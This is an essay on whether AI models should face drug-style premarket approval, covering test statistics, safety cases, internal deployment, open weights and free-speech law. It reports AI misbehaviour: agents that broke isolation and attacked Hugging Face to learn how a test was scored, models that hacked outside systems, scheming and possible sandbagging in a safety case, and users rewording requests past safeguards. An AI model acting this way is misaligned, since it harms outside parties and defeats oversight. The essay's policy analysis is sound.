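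A developer can test the model itself much faster than it can test people using it. Suppose the developer sends n dangerous requests and the model refuses them all. If the true failure rate were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5 percent when p is about 3/n. After 3,000 refusals in a row, the developer can therefore be 95 percent confident that the model fails less than about once in 1,000 requests. If people sent it a million such requests a year, up to about 1,000 could still succeed.

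People who want to get around a safeguard keep rewording their requests until one works, and they may then tell others. A failure rate measured on a random sample of requests can be far lower than the rate at which these people succeed.

A careless drug trial usually hurts the sponsor, because noise and badly followed instructions make it harder to show that the drug works. But carelessness would help an AI developer if "no significant difference" counted as proof of safety, because the developer could recruit too few people, or teach them badly, and find nothing. Requiring the developer to rule out a stated rise in performance removes the advantage of a small trial, since the result would be too uncertain to pass, but not the advantage of poor teaching. One remedy would be to add a third group with help from a human expert. If that group did no better than the internet group, the regulator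 would know that the trial couldn't detect useful help.

### Who will apply for approval

The right standard of proof also depends on who turns up to be tested. Tetenov (2016), in *An economic theory of statistical testing*, considers a company that knows whether its product is any good and a regulator that doesn't. The company has to pay for the trial. If it knows the product is bad, it will still apply whenever

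chance of passing by mistake × profit from approval > cost of the trial

The regulator can therefore keep bad products away by setting the chance of a mistaken pass no higher than the cost divided by the profit. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates et al., 2022) develops the same idea and points out that a lower standard encourages companies to run more trials of products that are less likely to work.

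Suppose a drug trial costs $50 million and the drug would earn $500 million if it passed. If a useless drug has a 5 percent chance of passing, testing one brings in an average of $25 million, which is less than the trial costs, so the company won't run it. Testing a useless drug would be profitable only if its chance of passing rose above 10 percent.

For an average late-stage drug trial, Tetenov puts this limit at about 15 percent, which is much laxer than the usual 2.5 percent. The gap doesn't show that the FDA is too strict, because companies are often honestly wrong about their drugs, and the cost of a trial doesn't screen out a drug that the company mistakenly believes in.

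AI evaluations are cheap by comparison. If an evaluation costs $1 million and approval is worth $1 billion, a 5 percent chance of a mistaken pass is worth $50 million to a developer with a dangerous model. To make applying unprofitable, the regulator would have to reduce that chance below 0.1 percent. The cost of training the model doesn't deter the developer from applying, because it has already spent that money before it decides whether to apply.

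A dangerous model may also hurt its developer's profit less than a useless drug hurts a drug company's. Doctors may eventually stop prescribing a drug that doesn't work, but a model that can help a few people build weapons may be just as useful to its other customers as one that can't.

A stricter evaluation can be inexpensive. For example, if a model gives dangerous help once in every 100 requests, raising the number of tests from 300 to about 690 cuts the chance that it passes by mistake from 5 percent to 0.1 percent. Errors are harder to reduce when the model has been trained on the test questions or the test measures the wrong thing, because more testing doesn't fix these problems.

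Retries make a mistaken pass more likely. If a developer could take a test with a 5 percent error rate 20 times and submit only its best result, it would have a 64 percent chance of at least one mistaken pass. A regulator would have to count every attempt, including those the developer didn't report.

The regulator could also change the rewards. A fine of about $52 million for failing would make the gamble unprofitable in this example, but it would also deter developers with good models who were unsure of passing. It might be better to tie the reward to the evidence. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (2026) extends the model to cases where the regulator decides how widely a company may sell its product. If passing a cheap test allowed only a small release worth $20 million, an error rate of 5 percent would be low enough to discourage the gamble.

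### Safety cases

No single trial or test could cover everything a regulator might want to know about a frontier model. A safety case combines many kinds of evidence in a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), British nuclear regulation introduced the method in 1965. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) divides a safety case into the objectives the system must meet, the arguments that it meets them, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which they hold.

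Drug law specifies the kind of study a sponsor must run, whereas a safety case lets the developer choose its evidence, as long as the decision-maker finds the whole argument persuasive. This flexibility suits a technology for which people haven't agreed on the right kind of study, but it also makes it easier for a developer to present its product favorably.

Clymer and colleagues show how such an argument could work for a model that has dangerous abilities but also has safeguards. The developer first argues that the only serious danger is a novice using the model in one particular way. It then pays skilled testers to get around the safeguards and records how long they take. It uses those times to estimate how many real novices would give up, and how much more harm the rest would do than they would without the model. It promises to keep testing after release and to fix any problem within about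 a month, before the risk reaches the threshold T.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 novices a year would make a serious attempt, and that 1 percent would succeed without the model and 3 percent with its unrestricted help. Without safeguards, the model would add two successes a year. If safeguards stopped three-quarters of the novices from getting any useful help, it would add half a success a year. The developer could then compare the expected harm with T.

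The whole argument fails if one of its main claims is false. If a case rests on ten independent claims and each is 95 percent likely to be true, the chance that all ten are true is about 60 percent. One claim in Clymer and colleagues' outline is that the safeguards will stay switched on. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that filters meant to block help with biological weapons had not run on its contractors' chats for eleven months. Contractors are a smaller and better-known group than the public, so this may have done no harm. But a safety case that relied on those filters running for every user would have been wrong for those eleven months.

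### Google DeepMind's case and its reviewers

Google DeepMind published a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro that addresses scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims that its developer doesn't share. The company argued that to do severe harm this way, a model would have to understand its own situation and be as good as the most skilled people at hiding what it was doing. Tests suggested that Gemini lacked these abilities, so the company concluded that the model could not do severe harm by scheming, whatever its aims were.

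This argument is a clever way to avoid having to prove that a model has good intentions. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how six outside reviewers examined it, working about one day a week for three months. They praised the argument's clarity and DeepMind's decision to publish it, but found several weak points.

The case did not define "severe harm" or make clear whether "internal deployment" meant use by a few researchers or by all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs services that much of the world relies on. Without these details, the reviewers could not say how strong the evidence needed to be.

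They also doubted that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers, and in 2012 a software error cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes. Both were accidents that involved no concealment. They show that ordinary checks can miss a single disastrous change, though not that a scheming model could cause such harm on purpose.

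The reviewers thought the tests moderately supported the claim that Gemini did badly on the tasks DeepMind had designed, but only weakly supported the claim that matters, which is that Gemini lacked these abilities in real use. The case also didn't rule out that the model had deliberately underperformed.

Other research suggests that this gap is common. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites a review of 445 language model benchmarks, which found that slightly under half had no evidence or argument that they measured what they claimed to. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) cites earlier work showing that models' rankings on many safety benchmarks closely follow their general ability. A developer could therefore report a better safety score for a new model just by making it more capable.

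*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) finds that minor changes to the instructions, the surrounding software or the amount of computation can also reverse a result. This matters more for a developer that has to prove safety than for a regulator that has to prove danger, because one success shows that a model can do something, but a failure may only mean that the testers asked in the wrong way. It is therefore difficult to prove with high confidence that a model cannot do a dangerous task, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

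Feakins and colleagues think AI developers have misunderstood what a safety case is for. Aircraft engines are safe because engineers made careful decisions from the start, and the tests before release are one check among many. In AI safety cases, developers mostly argue that a finished model is safe because nobody could make it do anything terrible. Feakins and colleagues want the case to begin before training, with decisions such as which data to leave out. This is good advice, but engineers know much more about why an engine holds together than anyone knows about why a model behaves as it does, so an AI safety case will have to rely more on tests of the finished product.

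They also warn of "paper safety", in which the document becomes a formality. Barrett and colleagues similarly worry that safety documents written with AI may read well even if nobody at the company understands them. They would require whoever approves a release to explain the argument, predict what would happen if parts of it failed, and say what he or she doesn't understand.

A developer's conclusion can also be correct without being proved. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and found that it relied on a small staff survey, in which Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, partly because of its own tests and other evidence that appeared after the model's release. But it said that the evidence in Anthropic's report was "inadequate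 to establish this", and that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report alone. Under a rule like the 1962 law's, a regulator with only that report should have refused to approve the model, even though the model was probably safe in this respect.

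## Differences between releasing a drug and releasing a model

Refusing approval would have kept that model from customers, but the risk that Anthropic and METR were assessing came from using models to automate AI research, which a company can do without releasing anything. A drug company earns almost nothing from a drug until it can sell it, so it eventually has to apply for approval. An AI developer can use an unapproved model to write its software and help design the next model.

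### Harm before release

By August 2026 Anthropic was using a model known as Model 2 "heavily" for coding and generating data and had no plans to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). In November, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Some were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. A strict rule on release would make that option more attractive. But as Anthropic told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and several incidents that year support this.

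In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 AI agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, were exchanging messages. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to learn how the test was scored. OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The model with the broadest confirmed role was for internal use only (Andrš, 2026, *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*).

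In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had broken into other organisations' systems. The models' instructions said they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. One incident happened in January, but Anthropic did not find it until August. The company concluded that the models had been reckless and too ready to believe they were in a simulation, although they had not tried to hide what they did.

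All four incidents happened in tests that Anthropic regularly runs before releasing a model, with the usual safeguards against hacking switched off. A law whose only requirement was more testing before release could therefore cause more such accidents. Having a government body run the tests would not remove the danger. Britain's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during its own tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

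Since the thalidomide disaster, drug sponsors have had to show the FDA their evidence and plans before testing a drug in people, and they usually start with a few dozen volunteers. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in its July experiments, and Hugging Face had not agreed to take part.

A comparable rule for AI would make a developer show that its test environment was sealed before running a dangerous test. The developer would start with a few agents, monitor them and report any escape within days. Starting with a few agents would not reveal everything, because the July agents did things together that none of them could have done alone. Checking that the environment was sealed might have helped more. Anthropic believes its own incidents would not have happened if the environments had been cut off from the internet as intended.

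Existing laws only partly cover developers' internal use of AI models. Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill of 2025, the government could have penalised a developer only for releasing a model to outsiders, according to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026). California's SB 53 goes further by requiring large developers to assess the risks of models they use extensively in-house, including the risk that a model gets round the company's oversight (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). But the law does not define "extensively", and the state receives a summary rather than the test results.

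In the European Union, putting an AI system into service inside the company that built it counts as deployment, but *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) notes that the law exempts earlier research and testing. The exemption might cover an accident like the one in July, at least for a model that nobody was yet using for other work.

annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposes a waiting period. The developer would send an auditor a short digital fingerprint of the model's weights, and could then use that version only for safety testing until a fixed time had passed, starting at 10 days and perhaps rising to 90. This would give testers time that competition might otherwise deny them. It would not have prevented the 2026 incidents, though, since those happened during testing. A developer needs one set of rules for how it tests a model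 and another for when its staff can start relying on it, much as drug law has one set for trials and another for sale.

### Published weights cannot be recalled

If a drug turns out to be dangerous, the FDA can order it off the market and try to recover what is left. In 1937, it recovered nearly all of the Elixir Sulfanilamide. Recovering nearly all the copies of an open-weight model would achieve almost nothing, because anyone with a remaining copy could make more.

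Withdrawing a drug does not heal the people it has already hurt, and switching off a hosted model does not undo an attack. But in both cases the harm stops growing. This affects how sure a regulator should be before release. Suppose a good model brings a benefit of 1 a month for a year, so B is 12, and a bad one does a net harm of 9 a month until somebody stops it. The highest acceptable chance that the model is bad is again B/(B + H):

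| | Months of harm | H | Highest acceptable chance that the model is bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model, switched off after one month | 1 | 9 | 57 percent |
| Hosted model, switched off after seven months | 7 | 63 | 16 percent |
| Open-weight model, never stopped | 12 | 108 | 10 percent |

The developer of the open-weight model has to show much more than a developer that could switch off a bad model after a month. But the advantage of hosting depends on somebody noticing the danger. If that took about seven months, as it took Anthropic to find its January incident, most of the advantage would disappear. It would also disappear if a single use could do most of the damage, as with a biological weapon.

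One sensible approach would be to let a developer host a model after providing moderate evidence, but require stronger evidence before it publishes the weights. Months of hosted use would provide some of that stronger evidence, but the developer would also have to test the model without its safeguards, because people can remove a published model's filters. This approach would be hardest on university groups and small companies, which may be able to publish weights but not run a service for thousands of users.

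Supporters of open weights have good arguments about their benefits. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on technology, said in Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) that losing access to Chinese open-weight models would be a "big problem for doing research". Researchers can alter an open-weight model and repeat each other's tests, whereas with a hosted model they can usually do only what the developer permits. A regulator that gets most of its evidence from developers should value this outside checking.

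Open weights also help competition, because a business that can run a model on its own computers does not depend on one supplier's prices or rules. David Sacks and other critics suspect that OpenAI and Anthropic warn about open weights partly because restrictions would hurt their competitors. The suspicion is reasonable, since both companies sell hosted models, but it doesn't refute the argument of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that a developer cannot revoke access to published weights or update their safeguards.

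The third benefit is defence. A hospital or power company could use an open-weight model to look for flaws in its own software without sending that software to anyone. Attackers can use the same model, so the net benefit depends on whether defenders can repair flaws as fast as attackers find them.

If these benefits doubled B to 24, the threshold for the open-weight model in the table would rise from 10 to 18 percent. The benefits of openness are therefore a reason to accept more risk, and a regulator that ignored them would refuse too many models. But a regulator that counted them would still need evidence about the risk.

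### Change and pace

A drug the FDA approved ten years ago is still the same molecule. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and in its September assessment it already treated Mythos 5.1 as newer than Mythos 5. That is three versions in about five months. If the company kept up that pace and a review of the first version took a year, as the typical FDA review did by the end of the 1990s, four newer versions would appear before the decision.

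*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, written in response to Hassett's remark that models should be "proven safe", compares the 10 to 15 years that a typical drug takes to develop with the 10 to 15 months that an AI model lasts. But the drug figure includes discovery and all trials, while the model figure starts after development ends. A fairer comparison is the share of its commercial life that each product loses to review. A one-year review of a drug that will sell for twelve years uses up about 8 percent of that life. For a model that will last twelve months, the same share is one month.

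The limit in Trump's June order is about a month. That is enough time to run automated tests and pay experts to attack the safeguards, but far too short for a laboratory trial like the one with 153 novices. An approval rule with the same limit would therefore have to accept weaker evidence about each model or use evidence from earlier models.

A regulator could use earlier evidence to approve a level of capability. Models scoring below a certain level on a set of dangerous tasks might go on sale with standard safeguards, and only those exceeding it would need a full review. Similarly, annawang's waiting period applies when a model is substantially more capable than the last one to complete its wait. Small improvements add up because the point of comparison stays fixed until another model completes the wait. If "substantially" meant ten points on some test, and each new version gained three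 points, the fourth new version would trigger another wait.

Judging models only by capability would miss differences in behaviour between equally capable models. When Anthropic rebuilt one of its incidents as a simulation, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with roughly 30 percent for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The company is unsure how well the simulation predicts real behaviour. Still, capability alone would have given a regulator no reason to worry more about Mythos 5 than about its successors, so the regulator would also need at least a short test of behaviour for every version.

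A regulator could also approve the developer. Aviation law does some of this already. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) explains that the FAA certifies an aircraft's design and separately approves the manufacture of copies. A licensed AI developer could release minor versions without separate approval as long as it followed agreed procedures, and would lose that freedom if it broke them. Releases would be quick, and a developer with several products would have a lot to lose by breaking the rules. But this approach relies on the company to notice its own failures, and OpenAI did not notice the July attack in time to stop it. Licensing makes more sense if outside auditors can read the company's records.

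Inspections on a fixed schedule are another possibility. In July 2026 Anthropic endorsed a Massachusetts bill that would have required independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months, while OpenAI endorsed a version without the tests. Testing every six months would not delay any release, but a version of Mythos could have been released and retired between two tests.

Users can modify a model after its release, whereas a doctor who prescribes a drug off-label doesn't alter the molecule. The developer of a hosted model can limit the changes customers make, so a regulator can reasonably hold the developer to those limits. For an open-weight model, the evidence should cover the most dangerous version that someone could make cheaply.

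Developers change their own models as well. The FDA can agree to changes in advance through plans that *RISED* (2026) traces to the agency's 2021 action plan on medical AI. These plans work when a company can foresee the change. The European rules require a new assessment when a model's capabilities change materially, but Kwon and Casper note that the developer decides what counts as material. A developer that wants to release quickly has a reason to call a change minor.

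### Harm to people who did not choose the product

A patient who takes a drug usually gets both the benefit and the side effects, and can refuse to take it. With AI, one person may get the benefit while another suffers the harm. Suppose a good model gives its user a benefit of 1, while a bad one does harm of 1 to the user and 8 to other people. A user who considers only their own interests should accept up to a 1/(1 + 1), or 50 percent, chance that the model is bad. If everyone's interests count, the limit is 1/(1 + 9), or 10 percent. Informing users and labeling models honestly would not close that gap, because most of the harm would still fall on other people.

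Drugs can also harm people who did not choose to take them. Thalidomide injured children in the womb, and overuse of antibiotics breeds resistant bacteria that infect other people. Some AI harms, meanwhile, fall on the user, as when someone follows bad medical advice from a chatbot and ends up in much the same position as a patient who takes a harmful drug. Warnings and a choice of products may be enough for harms of that kind.

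Harm to outsiders strengthens the case for some public control, because neither the seller nor the buyer has enough reason to prevent it. That control need not be premarket approval. If developers were liable for the damage their models did to other people, they would have a reason to test carefully without waiting for a regulator. The SAFE AI Act would impose some liability of this kind. Approval has the most to add for the largest harms, where liability works badly because a company cannot pay out more than it owns and it may be impossible to trace an attack to a particular model.

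### Models published abroad

Keeping thalidomide off the American market protected most Americans, even though companies sold it elsewhere, because the drug hurt only people who took it and their children. But attackers can use a hacking model published in another country against an American hospital, even if selling the model is illegal in the United States.

An American approval rule could stop companies that do business in the United States from selling a foreign model or building it into their products. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July 2026 that Chinese models should meet the same standards as American ones, although Axios noted that there were no detailed American standards yet. But criminals would ignore such a rule. If a strong model were freely available abroad, banning it at home could leave hospitals and banks, which would obey the ban, with weaker tools than their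 attackers had.

People have doubted the value of holding models back since developers began doing it. When OpenAI released GPT-2, an early language model, in stages in 2019, the engineer Chip Huyen said the delay was not very useful because others could easily replicate the work. But she thought the delay might set a useful precedent, according to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*.

How much a national rule achieves depends on how soon an equivalent model appears abroad. If Sacks was right that one would appear within six months, refusing to approve an American model gives defenders at most six more months. That delay would be a poor reason to refuse approval permanently.

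However, the foreign model's arrival may depend on the American model's release. American officials accuse Chinese companies of "distillation", or training a model on the outputs of someone else's. If the accusation is right, holding back an American model would also slow its foreign copies, so the rule would achieve more than its critics expect. But advocates of open weights warn that a campaign against distillation could restrict models that foreign developers built independently. Officials who cite distillation to defend the rule would need to show which models were copies.

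### Is a model speech?

Under the First Amendment, American courts are especially hostile to prior restraint, in which the government blocks speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that a drug-style approval process for "speech-generating tools" would probably be unconstitutional for this reason. Londoño adds that officials could use their control over a product that creates expression to punish companies they dislike.

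The leading case on licensing expression is *Freedman v. Maryland*, 380 U.S. 51 (1965). Since 1916, Maryland had required exhibitors to submit films to state censors before showing them. Ronald Freedman showed a film without doing so, and the state convicted him. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed the conviction. According to the summary in the U.S. Reports, the censor must bear the burden of proving that the Constitution does not protect the film. Any restraint before a court rules must be as short as possible, and the court must rule promptly. The state may still require exhibitors to submit every film, but the censor must issue a licence or go to court within a brief, specified period.

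These rules are close to the opposite of the 1962 drug law:

| | Drugs under the 1962 law | Films under *Freedman* |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to submit something | The sponsor | The exhibitor |
| Who has to persuade | The sponsor | The censor |
| Who has the final say | The FDA, with a court that accepts its findings if substantial evidence supports them | A court |
| If the government does nothing | The drug stays off the market | The censor may not simply wait, and must license the film or go to court |

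*Freedman* did not abolish film censorship. Maryland rewrote its law and kept censoring films until 1981, according to MTSU's *Freedman v. Maryland (1965)*. But if a court decided that AI models deserved the same protection as films, a law like the MONITOR Act would be at serious risk of being struck down, because it would keep a model off the market until the regulator approved it. The Senate's September draft might fail too, because it would have required the company to go to court to challenge a block.

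It is unclear whether models deserve First Amendment protection. The best-known software case began when the mathematician Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle, for which the government required an export licence. In 1996 a federal district court agreed with him that the source code, the version people write and read, was speech. The Ninth Circuit distinguished source code from object code, which only gives instructions to a machine. Mark and Scher point out that the case never produced a binding precedent. Courts have since considered how far a program is expressive and how far it is functional. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was partly speech, but upheld an order against posting it because the order targeted what the program did.

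On this reasoning, Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. The argument is plausible because no one reads billions of numbers to learn what the developer thinks, although a researcher who publishes weights for others to study might disagree. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect text that people produce with a model's help. They think an approval requirement would probably survive as an "administrative" prior restraint with suitable procedures, even if the protection extended to models themselves. They are more worried about whether an agency could make rules fast enough. They also think secrecy rules for AI research would face a much stricter test, requiring the government to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat.

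Mark and Scher may be too confident about approval, because the system they describe requires the company to demonstrate safety, but *Freedman* puts the burden on the government. A rule might avoid this problem if it ignores the content of a model's output. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a permit system for events in public parks did not need *Freedman*'s safeguards, because it did not judge the content of anyone's speech. A rule that tested only whether a model could break into computers would have a better chance of being upheld than one that tested whether its answers were honest or what political opinions they expressed.

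The best argument for regulation is that breaking into a computer is conduct rather than speech, whether a person or a program does it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face wrote messages to one another, but the attack was not expression. The argument is harder to apply to biological weapons, where a model may contribute only words. The government would have to argue that detailed help with a weapon is more like taking part in a crime than publishing a textbook, and a court might ask how much the help added.

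No court has settled whether the government may require approval before a developer releases an AI model. A cautious legislator could divide the burden of proof to fit *Freedman*. The developer would have to submit the model and its test results, and the regulator would then have, say, 30 days to approve the release or persuade a judge to stop it. This would deal with developers that never test their models or hide the results, but inconclusive evidence would no longer keep a model off the market.
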